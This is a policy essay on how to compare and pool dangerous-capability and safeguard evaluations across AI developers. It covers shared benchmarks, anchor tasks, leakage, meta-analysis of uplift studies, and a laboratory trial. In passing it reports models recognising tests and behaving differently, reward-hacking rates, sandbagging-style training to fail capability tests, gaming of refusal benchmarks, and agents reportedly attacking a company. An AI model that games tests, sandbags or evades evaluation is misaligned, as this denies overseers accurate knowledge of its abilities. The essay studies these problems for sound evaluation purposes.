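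| The tester | They can assume similar skill and habits behind every result | The access that each developer gives |

A government could standardise one part of a test and leave the rest to developers. For example, it could require every developer to assume the same attacker but let each choose its own tasks.

### What exists so far

Reporting standards are the most developed. STREAM already covers chemical and biological benchmarks, and Anthropic published more general advice in *Building strong safety evaluations* in November 2026. That title is a little misleading for readers interested in dangerous capabilities, because the advice is about testing whether a model responds well to a given input, "rather than measuring specific capabilities".

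Some of the advice still applies to capability tests. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports that Anthropic wants developers to state statistical uncertainty and document their configurations so that others can reproduce a result. Anthropic also wants them to check AI graders against human experts. Business Standard adds that Anthropic says these graders may favour longer answers and models from their own company. If each developer graded its own model with another of its models, every score could be somewhat too high. A common grader wouldn't fully solve this, because it might favour its own maker's models.

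The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends that a developer comparing two models prompt both in the same way, test them at similar stages of development, repeat the test with varied prompts, and check that a low score doesn't come from refusals or deliberate underperformance. But this advice is mainly meant for comparing a new model with one that has already been assessed, and two companies could both follow it and still use different prompts and budgets. The Forum also accepts that any method which rigorously links evidence to conclusions may be equally valid. The Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* draws on interviews and workshops to record high-level practices that its member companies share, but it does not set a protocol.

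The American and British AI institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. More recently, the EU's AI Office and its British and Australian counterparts ran a small cybersecurity exercise together. These exercises give institutes practice in agreeing on methods, but each covered too few models to compare the leading developers.

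Many developers already use the same public benchmarks. The Forum lists LAB-Bench, which covers practical research tasks, and WMDP, which covers knowledge related to weapons, as common choices for biology. But companies often alter these tests, as they did with ProtocolQA.

OpenAI and Anthropic tried another way of sharing tasks in 2025. According to OpenAI, each company ran its internal safety tests on the other's publicly released models. Both companies' models therefore went through the same tests, without either company having to adopt the other's. The tests included jailbreaking (getting round a model's safeguards) and deception. Testing for dangerous capabilities this way would be harder, because each company would probably have to give its rival a version of its model without safeguards.

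Safeguards have no agreed test either. GovAI, a research organisation, makes seven recommendations in *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*. Developers would test safeguards on shared benchmarks and report results separately for each category of biological risk and for harmless requests that the model wrongly refuses. They would also report how easily people can bypass the safeguards and how the model performs once the safeguards are bypassed. Each major version of a product would need its own results, so Anthropic would report separately on Fable and Mythos. GovAI acknowledges that the proposal is incomplete, since current tests mostly leave out access controls and monitoring after release.

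The same GovAI report sketches "safeguard levels", which would show whether a product's protections are adequate against different kinds of attacker. This would be a step towards a shared definition of the attacker and a shared threshold, which hardly exist today. Companies would first have to make their own thresholds explicit. In November 2026, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached its threshold for novel biological weapons. In the relevant exercise, no team's report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with the decision but asks what higher score would have changed it. If Anthropic had named a limit, such as 5, a regulator could ask whether other developers should use it too.

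Several outside testers work with more than one developer. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and it also works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, according to *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). But the field has no uniform rules, according to NPR. The closest thing to a common set of rules is AEF-1, a standard for evaluators that SecureBio helped write. It covers access, conflicts of interest and disclosure, but lets each evaluator choose its own methods.

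The kind of outside evaluation now spreading may do little to make results comparable across developers. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators inside a company try to confirm or refute its specific claims about safety. This could expose a weak argument better than any common test. But companies make different claims, so the evaluators' results would cover different things. Dario Amodei went further on 30 November and proposed mandatory tests run by government agencies or licensed third parties, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Results from several licensed testers would be comparable only if the licence also fixed much of the method.

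### How quickly a common test goes out of date

The usual objection to common tests is that a government might lock in a bad one, or a good one that soon saturates, which means the leading models all score near the top and the test stops being useful. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* gives two examples of how fast this can happen. Models reached human level within a year on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions released in 2023. LAB-Bench came out in July 2024, and by September OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on its task of correcting errors in laboratory instructions, compared with about 79% for human experts.

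Legislation takes effect more slowly than models improve on such tests. In Illinois, the law's first duties start six months after enactment. If lawmakers had written the LAB-Bench task into a similar law in July 2024, a model would have nearly matched the experts before the law took effect.

A low score on a saturated test can still help to rule out danger in a weaker model. But the test can't show which of the leading models is more dangerous, and comparing those models is the main reason to have a common test.

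Making the questions harder isn't always enough as models improve. The Frontier Model Forum describes how a developer may also need to change the kind of test, perhaps moving from benchmark comparisons to tests of particular skills, and finally to simulations of much of an attack. A law that required every developer to use the same set of questions would still let them do more, but some might treat those questions as sufficient.

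Tests can also become less reliable over time without any visible change in their scores. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that a simulated environment may seem realistic to one generation of models and obviously artificial to the next. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. OpenAI found that some models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases. Models that did better on the test still tended to do better in real use, so the test remained useful for comparing models, even though its scores didn't match the rates in real use. This is only indirect evidence about capability tests, because OpenAI was measuring behaviour rather than dangerous ability.

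All of this counts against writing particular tasks into a statute, but much less against having a public body set tasks that it can replace, as in Hassabis's plan for quarterly updates. Frequent updates do make scores harder to compare over time. If the test changes completely between March and September, nobody can tell whether a higher score in September reflects a better model or easier questions.

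### Leaks, tuning and shared mistakes

When many developers use the same questions, the questions tend to spread and may end up in models' training data. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, OpenAI published an audit in February 2026 showing that leading models had been trained on some of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark in which models fix real software bugs. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability.

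If a test leaks, models usually score higher on it. This makes a developer's model look better on a coding benchmark, but on a dangerous-capability test it makes the model look more dangerous than it is, which few companies want. A developer that wanted to cheat on such a test would have to train the model to fail those tasks while keeping the underlying ability.

Safeguard tests are easier to game. A developer could train its model to refuse the shared list of dangerous prompts and report a high refusal rate, even if the model still answered the same requests when they were reworded. This could also happen by accident if the prompts ended up in the model's training data. GovAI's proposal for shared safeguard benchmarks therefore depends heavily on keeping at least some of the prompts secret.

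The audit of SWE-bench Verified also found mistakes in the benchmark itself. OpenAI examined 138 of the 500 problems that models often failed, and at least 59.4% of those examined had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. That rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI deliberately looked where faults were most likely. Still, at least 82 or so problems were faulty, about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that could fix every bug might have scored only about 84%.

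Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had similar trouble with FrontierMath, its set of very hard mathematics problems. In June 2026, it published a corrected version, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, after finding errors in 42% of the problems. Specialists had written and reviewed the problems, so careful preparation does not guarantee a sound test.

Neither benchmark tests weapons or cyberattack capabilities, although the Frontier Model Forum lists SWE-bench, the source of the Verified set, among the tests used to assess autonomous abilities. A check that rejects correct solutions would have worse consequences in a mandatory test for dangerous capabilities. It would make every model look less capable, so every developer could wrongly conclude that its model was safe.

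Separate tests offer some protection against this. Suppose five developers' models all have the same dangerous ability, and each test has a 20% chance of missing it. If the five tests fail independently, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.2^5, or about 0.03%. If everyone uses the same test and its flaw affects every model, the chance is 20%. On average, one developer in five is falsely reassured either way. But with separate tests, at least one developer would almost certainly detect the ability, and the others could then recheck their models.

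The advantage of separate tests is smaller than these figures suggest, because developers borrow the same public benchmarks and probably share some blind spots. A single audit of a common test can also correct every developer's results. Outsiders could find the faults in SWE-bench Verified because they could inspect it. A company's private test may contain just as many mistakes, and outsiders may never check it.

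### Linking different tests with anchor tasks

Developers could also keep their own tests and link them with a few anchor tasks, which every developer would run under the same conditions. Exam boards use similar methods to link exams from different years.

Suppose model A scores 70% on its developer's private test and model B scores 50% on a different private test. A seems more capable from these scores, but on the anchor tasks A scores 40% and B scores 60%.

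Percentages are awkward to compare because improving from 85% to 95% is usually harder than improving from 50% to 60%. Analysts can convert each score, p, to log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p). A score of 50% becomes 0, 40% becomes −0.405, 60% becomes 0.405 and 70% becomes 0.847. In the Rasch model, the simplest statistical model, the log-odds of a score equal the AI model's ability minus the test's difficulty.

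The calculation then takes three steps:

1. Set the difficulty of the anchor tasks at 0. A's ability is then −0.405 and B's is 0.405, so B is ahead by 0.81.
2. Find the difficulty of each private test by subtracting the log-odds of the score from the ability. A's test comes out at −0.405 − 0.847 = −1.25, and B's at 0.405 − 0 = 0.41. B's test is harder by about 1.66.
3. Use these figures to estimate how each model would have done on the other developer's test.

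| | Anchor tasks | A's private test | B's private test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 70% | 31% (estimated) |
| Model B | 60% | 84% (estimated) | 50% |

The original scores of 70% and 50% had the models in the wrong order because A took a much easier test.

This conclusion depends on two assumptions, one of which is that all three tests measure the same ability. Suppose the anchor tasks and B's private test cover virology, A's private test covers DNA design, and A is better at DNA design than at virology. The calculation would then wrongly attribute A's strength in DNA design to an easy test, and wrongly predict 84% for B. Anchor tasks should therefore come from the same narrow field as the tests they link, so analysts would need separate sets for biology and hacking, and perhaps several within each.

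The other assumption is that the tasks within each test are equally difficult. If 70% of A's private test were trivial and the rest impossible for any current model, B would score 70% on it, not 84%, and so would almost any other capable model. Analysts can relax this assumption by estimating each task's difficulty separately, but they need task-by-task results from many models, which developers rarely publish.

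The number of anchor tasks matters too. With only 20 in this example, the 95% confidence interval for B's lead would run from about −0.5 to 2.1, so A might be ahead. With 50 tasks, the interval would run from just above 0 to 1.6, and with 200, from 0.4 to 1.2. A small, cheap set can detect large differences between models but not modest ones.

The tasks also have to suit current models. If A scored 98% and B scored 99%, the gap in log-odds would be 0.70, nearly as large as in the example, but it would come from one question in a hundred. Analysts would have to replace tasks as models improved, but they could keep part of the old set each time so that scores from March and September stayed on one scale.

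Anchor tasks still have the other problems of common tests. If A's developer trained it on the anchors and its score rose from 40% to 60%, the models would look equal and the estimated difficulty of A's private test would be wrong too. An error in the anchors would affect every comparison that used them. But because each developer would still run its own test, a faulty anchor set would be less likely to hide a danger from the whole industry.

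### Who could keep the questions secret

SecureBio's *Principles and Practices for Model Assessment* describes how an outside tester can protect its questions. SecureBio keeps some tasks private and regularly compares models' scores on those with their scores on the tasks it shares. A model that does much better on the shared tasks may have seen them in training. SecureBio also adds unusual marker text to its tests so it can search for leaked copies. It gives developers only summary scores, because results for each task would show them what to tune, and its terms forbid them to train on any part of the tests.

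Some questions still reach the developer, because testing a model that runs on a company's servers usually means sending the questions there and relying on the company not to keep or use them. Rotating the questions limits the damage, since a stolen question is of little use once the tester has retired it. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulates how developers and regulators respond to different kinds of benchmark, including one that hides 30% of its questions and counts only those towards the score. Developers could study the rest to learn what the test requires.

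Keeping test questions secret makes mistakes in them harder to find. Epoch keeps most FrontierMath problems private, which limits how many people can notice an error. A tester could publish harmless questions after retiring them and let a few outside experts check the current ones. Questions that would help someone build a weapon would have to stay secret permanently, so readers would have to rely on those experts to find any mistakes in them.

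No individual developer could credibly hold the common set of tests, because it would know the answers to tests its own models had to take. One candidate is SecureBio, a nonprofit that already has suitable tests and works with several companies. It refuses any funding that depends on its results and doesn't let developers control its work. But it accepts money from some developers to cover its costs, and it needs their permission to test models before release. The industry body that Hassabis wants would have more money and staff, but its largest funders would have the most to gain from lenient tests.

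A government institute is better suited to hold weapons-related tasks, since it can use classified knowledge and doesn't depend on the companies for money. It would still need a legal right to test the models. The EU's AI Office comes closest to having that right. Its experts could run the same hidden anchor tasks in every Article 92 investigation. American institutes test by agreement, so a developer that expected a bad result could decline.

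## Collecting results centrally and reviewing them together

Agreeing on common tests would take time, and meanwhile developers keep producing results with their own methods. Someone could collect those results in one place without changing how anyone tests. The collection would be useful only if each entry recorded the test conditions along with the score. Comparing scores alone would have all the same problems as comparing model reports.

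### What each entry would have to contain

Every Eval Ever, the shared file format and public database from Batzner and colleagues, is a good starting point for such a record. The table lists the information an analyst would need to reuse a dangerous-capability result and shows whether the format has a place for each item.

| What to record | What can go wrong without it | Place in Every Eval Ever |
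|---|---|---|
| Model version, down to the checkpoint | Analysts mix up two versions with different abilities | Yes |
| Safeguards switched on | A refusal looks like ignorance | Only as an extra detail |
| Elicitation | A weak effort looks like a weak model | Partly: prompts, tools and token limits |
| Harness and its version | A software difference looks like a difference between models | Yes |
| Result on each question or task | Nobody can check the marking or estimate how hard each question is | Yes, optional |
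| Number of attempts | The best of ten tries looks like a single try | Yes, optional |
| Uncertainty | A chance gap looks real | Yes, optional |
| Human baseline | Nobody can tell whether a score is worrying | Partly: some entries list "Human" as if it were a model |
| Failed or abandoned tests | The surviving tests give a slanted picture | Only errors on single questions |

A field for safeguards would be easy to add. Failed and abandoned tests are much harder to record, because outsiders usually don't know that they happened. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a collection of publicly reported failures of AI agents, gives no failure rates or company rankings because public reports don't show how much people used each agent. Similarly, when a developer publishes three reassuring tests, readers can't tell whether it ran three or thirty. To make the record complete, the developer would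 have to open an entry when it starts a test, then either complete the entry or explain why it stopped the test.

### What Every Eval Ever has found

The database contains about 200,000 results, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. About 71% come from alphaXiv, a website for discussing research papers. The results arrived in 31 formats, which a converter can translate. Missing settings are a bigger problem because they can't be restored if nobody recorded them. More than 98% of entries don't identify the service that ran the model. Averaged across formats with equal weight, only 23% of entries include the temperature (a setting for how random the answers are) or the limit on answer length.

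Even so, Batzner and colleagues could use the better entries to study harnesses. On a benchmark that asks AI agents to reproduce published research, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 78% with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and 42% with the CORE-Agent harness. The older Opus 4.1 scored 42% with Claude Code and 51% with CORE-Agent. Switching from CORE-Agent to Claude Code raised Opus 4.5's score by 36 points and lowered Opus 4.1's by 9, so an analyst couldn't correct for the harness by adding a fixed number to every score.

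The results on individual questions revealed problems that final scores would not have shown. The team re-ran three older open models on 14 benchmarks from HELM, a public testing system, and compared the new scores with the official ones question by question, making 42 comparisons. In three of them, all on the same benchmark, the two sets of 1,000 questions were numbered in the same way but had no questions in common. A software library had changed the order of the rows in a table, so the same instructions picked different questions. Anyone who had matched the questions by number would have unknowingly compared answers to unrelated questions.

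In another comparison, one model scored zero on a reasoning test in the official records but above zero in the new run. In the official run, the model had started each answer with a line break, which the system treated as the end of the answer, so it graded empty text. If a faulty run like this were the only result on a dangerous-capability test, the zero would look like evidence that the model lacked the capability.

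The team also used the Rasch model to estimate the difficulty of individual questions in three datasets, whereas the anchor-task calculation applied it to whole tests. Questions from a word-game test generally came out harder, and varied more in difficulty, than questions from GPQA, the set of graduate-level science questions. The team concludes that GPQA may soon stop distinguishing between models. But it fitted the Rasch model to each dataset separately, and different AI models had taken each one, so a question's estimated difficulty is relative to the models that took that test.

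Re-running tests is sometimes cheaper than collecting old results. Batzner and colleagues estimate that re-running everything in the database would cost roughly $220,000 to $370,000 at ordinary prices for good models. They give this as a reason to share results, which holds for university researchers, but a government could easily afford the re-runs and would get results with every setting on record. However, the estimate is calculated as if every test were a simple quiz. Long agent tasks would raise it by orders of magnitude, and human uplift studies are expensive to repeat. A central record of dangerous-capability evidence should therefore give priority to those two kinds of test. Every Eval Ever already accepts agent tasks, but its format describes how a model did on a benchmark, so an uplift study would need new fields for the participants, the comparison group and the time allowed.

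The project's rules for disputes would suit an official record too. Nobody can change an entry once it has been accepted. A contributor who finds a mistake adds a corrected entry that points to the old one, and the maintainers can mark an entry as disputed or retracted without deleting it. If a developer complains that someone tested its model with an out-of-date harness, the maintainers keep the result, note the complaint and invite a new submission. Researchers who relied on the original figure can still find it.

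### The partial collections that exist

SecureBio has put all its scores for AI models on a public dashboard. The scores cover nine companies, more than three years and over a dozen measures, including the strength of safeguards. Because SecureBio runs every test itself with identical settings, an analyst can compare these scores far more reliably than scores from five model reports. The dashboard also combines them into a single Bio Capabilities Index. But identical settings don't remove the effect of refusals, so the index still needs a rule for models that refuse most of a test, as Claude Opus 4 did.

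Gray Swan, an AI security company, has launched a Frontier Hazard Tracker to collect independent test results. According to iAfrica, it covers 17 benchmarks, mostly about how models behave and how easily people can manipulate them. One measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. Rates ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

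That range is too wide to be due to chance, but smaller gaps are harder to interpret. Claude Opus 5.5 had a rate of 4.1%. The test has only 25 scenarios, so a single failure would have produced a rate of 4% if Gray Swan had run each scenario once. The 0.8% figure therefore presumably comes from repeated runs. An analyst would need the number of runs to judge whether Astra is really better than Opus 5.5.

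Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests and controls what it publishes, but some of the companies it ranks are also its customers. *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab* (Link, 2026) names Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as users of Gray Swan's security platform.

The EU's AI Office receives much more detail about each company's own tests than these two collections contain, but the tests differ between companies and the public can't see the full reports.

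METR has come closest to a confidential review across companies. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, such as how they use those models internally, for its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. METR then published conclusions about the industry as a whole. So rival companies will sometimes show sensitive material to the same outsider, but these companies took part voluntarily and any of them could decline next time. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and free use of their models.

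### Secrets, rivals and hazardous details

A fuller record would also contain more information that someone wants to keep private. For biology tests, the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* (March 2025) sorts information into three tiers by how widely a developer should share it.

| Who should see it | Examples |
|---|---|
| The public | The research question, the broad method, who took part, the main findings, full results on public benchmarks, the study's limitations |
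| Trusted networks, such as government agencies, vetted researchers and other developers | Full threat scenarios, detailed methods, detailed interpretation of the results, the broad approach to elicitation |
| Only those responsible for protecting the model, such as its developer or the relevant government agencies | Specific ways to exploit the model, training data, private test sets |

The Forum drew these tiers from discussions among its member companies and other experts, who disagreed about elicitation. Many wanted developers to describe it publicly. As a compromise, a developer might publish its general approach or the number of hours it spent, and share the rest only within trusted networks. Some information can also move between tiers. A developer could tell more people about a way to exploit its model once it has fixed the problem, or after a set period such as 12 months.

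The tiers are a sensible way to handle hazardous details, but they create a statistical problem for anyone who relies on the public tier. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some experts want more openness when a company claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability, since outsiders need to check that claim. When a model has crossed a threshold, researchers may keep most of the potentially harmful information private and publish little more than a level of risk. Each choice is reasonable, but together they would produce a public record with detailed accounts of reassuring tests and little detail on alarming ones.

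A reviewer with access to the second tier could avoid this by analysing all the studies and publishing only the combined estimate. Much of the analysis wouldn't require hazardous text. An analyst can estimate a question's difficulty from which models answered it correctly, without reading the question. Every Eval Ever already gives each question a code computed from its wording and correct answer, so two testers can compare codes to confirm that they used the same question. A restricted record could include the codes and marks without the questions.

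Trade secrets need a similar arrangement. A developer could disclose its elicitation methods and private tests only to a reviewer that sells no competing model and must keep them confidential.

Competition law is a greater concern when developers share results directly with each other, as the Forum's second tier would allow. Competition authorities generally worry about rivals exchanging current information about their products. An unreleased model's test scores show how capable it is and may suggest when it will launch. The legal risk is much lower if each company reports separately to an independent body that publishes only combined or older figures. A legal duty to file would lower the risk further, because the companies would not be making an agreement among themselves. The exemption Amodei requested was for coordination between developers on safety, which goes well beyond sending test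 results to a reviewer.

### What a pooled review can and can't estimate

Averaging test scores from different AI models doesn't produce a more accurate score, because each score measures a different model. On the virology test, SecureBio measured 52% for the unreleased GPT-5.5, and Anthropic measured 58% for Mythos 5.1. The average, 55%, doesn't describe either model, and adding more models wouldn't bring it closer to any true value. In medicine, researchers often combine several trials of one drug, and the average is usually more accurate than any single trial because they all try to measure the same effect.

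Other quantities, such as the effect of elicitation, do recur from study to study. If every developer tested its model with a basic setup and then with its best one, analysts could compare the gains across different tests, preferably after converting the scores to log-odds. The results would help a developer decide how large a safety buffer to leave below a threshold. The gains would vary, as they did for the two Claude models with different harnesses, so a cautious developer would look at the largest gains as well as the average.

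A review could also examine how well test scores predict human uplift. Each model with both a score on a shared virology test and an uplift study provides one data point. With enough data points, analysts could estimate how much uplift to expect from a model that scores 60%, and how uncertain that estimate is. They are far from being able to do this, because researchers have published perhaps a dozen controlled studies of biological uplift, and the tasks in those studies range from quiz questions to attack plans to real laboratory work in a 2025 trial.

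Developers' past forecasts are probably the easiest evidence to pool. Suppose five developers each make four forecasts, each giving their next model a 10% chance of crossing a capability threshold. If the forecasts are accurate, models should cross the threshold in about two of the twenty cases. If they cross it in six, the developers were probably too confident that their models would stay below it, because accurate forecasts would lead to six or more crossings only about 1% of the time. A similar rate among one company's four forecasts would be much weaker evidence. The 1% figure assumes that the forecasts are independent, but one unexpected advance in AI could make several of them wrong at once.

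Before pooling results, reviewers have to check that the studies address the same question. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label partly because safety researchers use the word for an increase in what people can do that may create a risk, while others use it for any gain in performance at work.

### Three invented uplift studies

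Suppose three teams each run an uplift study of the same AI model. In each study, one group attempts planning tasks with the model and another group attempts them with only internet search. The result is the first group's success rate divided by the second's, so a ratio of 1 means no uplift.

Analysts combine the natural logarithms of such ratios, because a doubling and a halving are then equally far from zero. The three studies have log ratios of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 (ratios of 1.22, 1.65 and 2.46), each with a standard error of 0.2. This is about as precise as a good real study. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* found a ratio of 4.16 with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87, which implies a standard error of about 0.24 for the log ratio.

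A meta-analysis gives more weight to more precise studies. These three are equally precise, so the pooled log ratio is their average, 0.533, and the pooled ratio is e^0.533, or 1.70. If all three studies measured the same true effect, the standard error of the average is 0.2/√3, or 0.115. The 95% interval for the log ratio is then 0.533 ± 1.96 × 0.115, which gives a ratio between 1.36 and 2.14. This interval excludes a ratio of 1, which the first study's own interval included.

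However, the three studies disagree too much for the assumption of one true effect to be convincing. To check this, analysts divide each study's distance from the average by that study's standard error, square the result and add up the three squares. Chance alone would produce a total of about 2, one less than the number of studies, but the total here is 6.17. I-squared, the share of the variation beyond what chance would explain, is therefore (6.17 − 2)/6.17, or 68%. One team may have recruited people who were better at using AI, or set tasks on which the model was more helpful.

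Analysts can allow for this by assuming that each study has its own true effect. The usual method estimates the variance between those effects at 0.083. Adding the 0.04 from each study's own standard error gives a total variance of 0.123 per study, which raises the standard error of the average to √(0.123/3), or 0.203. The pooled ratio is still 1.70, but the interval widens to about 1.15 to 2.54.

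Even that interval is probably too narrow, because three studies are too few to estimate precisely how much the true effects vary. A common correction for small numbers of studies widens it to between 0.71 and 4.08, which now includes a ratio of 1. Regulators therefore have reason to doubt any precise pooled estimate based on three studies.

If the teams had tested three different models, the average would be even less useful. An official would mainly want to know about the model with a ratio of 2.46, and averaging that ratio with those of two weaker models would hide the danger.

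### When a study is missing

Researchers in many fields leave unexciting results unpublished. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) cites work by Franco and colleagues that linked selective reporting to a "file drawer" of negative or null results. Suppose a fourth team studied the same model with the same precision, found no uplift (a log ratio of 0) and never published. The table shows how including its study, and perhaps another like it, would have changed the estimate.

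| Studies included | Pooled ratio | 95% interval, one true effect | 95% interval, varying effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three published studies | 1.70 | 1.36 to 2.14 | 1.15 to 2.54 |
| Plus one null study | 1.49 | 1.23 to 1.81 | 1.02 to 2.19 |
| Plus two null studies | 1.38 | 1.16 to 1.64 | 0.98 to 1.93 |

One missing study reduces the estimated uplift from 70% to 49%. If two are missing and the effects vary, the evidence no longer rules out the possibility that a model gives no help.

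Leaving out a study could just as well make the pooled estimate too low. A developer may want to hide a study that shows large uplift, or may withhold it for the security reasons the Forum describes. If the missing study had found a log ratio of 1.3, including it would have raised the pooled ratio from 1.70 to 2.06. Reviewers who know only that a study is missing can't tell whether their estimate is too high or too low.

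Statistical methods can sometimes detect selective reporting. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tested for it in general AI benchmarks by comparing models' estimated ability on benchmarks that a leading developer had publicly reported at least once with their ability on the rest. A gap could mean that companies train for the tests they publicise or publish only flattering scores. The paper found no statistically significant evidence of either. This is mildly encouraging, but developers usually benefit from low scores on dangerous-capability tests, so the result is weak evidence about how they report those. This method also can't detect tests that appear in no public source.

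Similar tools for meta-analysis mostly detect small studies with suspiciously large effects, so they are unlikely to find anything among three studies of equal size. A more reliable remedy is for researchers to register each study before they know the result, as medical researchers do with clinical trials. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) cites PREP-eval, a protocol of this kind that Carro and colleagues have drafted for AI tests. With studies registered in advance, a reviewer could count those whose results are missing and recalculate the estimate under different assumptions about those results.

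### Who could run a standing review

The best-known review in this field is the *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio chairs. It is a narrative review, in which experts read the evidence and explain in prose what they think it shows. It doesn't combine uplift studies into one estimate or provide a dataset that readers could use to calculate their own.

A narrative review suits much of the subject because its writers can weigh a red-team exercise, a benchmark and a real incident together, which no formula can do well, and can explain why a set of studies shouldn't be averaged. But readers have to trust the writers' choice of studies and how much weight they give each one. Systematic reviewers publish their rules for finding and including studies beforehand and list every study they leave out, so someone who disagrees can change a rule and see whether the conclusion changes.

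The Report could add a small systematic review to each edition, on a question such as how much elicitation raises scores. It already has international backing and a respected panel of experts. But the panel has no legal right to developers' unpublished results, so its reviews would share any bias in the public record. The volunteers behind Every Eval Ever would be well placed to keep the public part of the record, but they have no legal right to unpublished results either. METR has seen more private material than either group, at developers' invitation.

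The EU's AI Office is the strongest candidate for the confidential part. It already receives full reports from the developers that have signed the code of practice. It could hire independent statisticians to combine the results each year, publish their methods in advance, and release estimates that don't reveal any single company's secrets. Protecting those secrets is difficult with only a handful of large developers. If a pooled estimate covers three companies, each can subtract its own result and learn the average of the other two. The Office might therefore have to delay publication until the models were no longer new, and a regulator deciding about the latest models would need the confidential version.

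## Whether the results track real danger and change decisions

A regulator could collect every developer's results, combine them correctly and still misjudge the danger. An accurate estimate protects people only if a company or an official acts on it.

Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers, recommends asking what someone claims about an AI system, what they tested, and what evidence connects the two. For dangerous capabilities, that connection is usually weak, because the claim is about a person carrying out an attack, while the test has a model answer questions or work through a task on a computer.

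### From a test score to an attack

Mythos 5.1 scored far above the human experts on the virology questions. An analyst who concludes from this that the model makes a biological attack more likely is assuming five things:

1. The model got its score by knowing the subject. Leaked questions or faulty marking can also produce a high score, and on a saturated test the score no longer shows which model knows more.
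2. The model can handle problems that differ from the test. Batalis points out that finding errors that someone planted in a published protocol is not the same as working out why a real experiment failed.
3. A novice can use what the model knows. This means asking good questions and noticing wrong answers.
4. The novice can do the physical work, which takes practical skills that are hard to learn from text.
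5. Someone who wants to cause harm gets this help and would have failed without it. Safeguards, the difficulty of obtaining materials and the risk of arrest all make this less likely.

Evidence for one of these assumptions is often poor evidence for the next. In *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*, Chen, Rabanser and colleagues give an example from software. AI agents do well on many programming tests, but in a randomised trial by METR, programmers who used AI tools took longer to finish their tasks. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make results informative outside the test setting. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said the problem grows as evaluators move from single models to groups of agents, because each addition brings new sources of variation.

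Even a test that correctly measures how much a model helps can leave out most of what determines the danger. Suppose a project has two planning stages and three laboratory stages, and a novice has a 50% chance of passing each planning stage and a 20% chance of passing each laboratory stage. If the stages are independent, the novice's chance of finishing is 0.5² × 0.2³, or 0.2%. A model that raises the chance of passing each planning stage to 90%, but doesn't help in the laboratory, raises the chance of finishing to 0.9² × 0.2³, or about 0.65%.

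The model has more than tripled the novice's chance of success, and a good planning test would detect that help. But the test would not show that the novice still fails more than 99 times in 100. How much the tripling matters depends on how many people try.

Low scores can also mislead, because a developer may not have tested the use that turns out to be dangerous. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that, until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Some of the most severe risks may arise much earlier, while the company is using the model internally. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Apollo argues that tests of a final version could not have caught this. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it is preparing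 to work as an evaluator inside AI companies, but its point about timing is sound.

*AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser, 2026) adds that researchers now have direct evidence of leading models recognising when they are being evaluated, which makes their scores harder to trust.

### A trial in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models helped novices with physical laboratory work, which most evaluations leave out. Luca Righetti, whose checklist became STREAM, is one of the study's two senior authors. The paper names two funders, one of which is the Frontier Model Forum. Both funders were consulted on aspects of the design, but neither had authority over it.

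The trial took place between June and August 2025. The 153 participants, who had very little laboratory experience, had 39 four-hour sessions to work on five tasks that together model the production of a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI alongside the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet only. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block risky requests. Participants in both groups had to find their own methods and choose their own materials, and could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

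The researchers had chosen the main outcome in advance: completing a core sequence of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Benchmarks might have suggested a much larger benefit from AI, since o3, one of the models in the trial, had scored about twice as high as the average expert on SecureBio's virology test.

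It is also far below the roughly fourfold gain in accuracy that *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* found for novices working at a computer. The two studies used different tasks and measures, so the gap can't be attributed to laboratory work alone, but it fits the idea that LLMs help novices less in the laboratory than on computer-based tasks.

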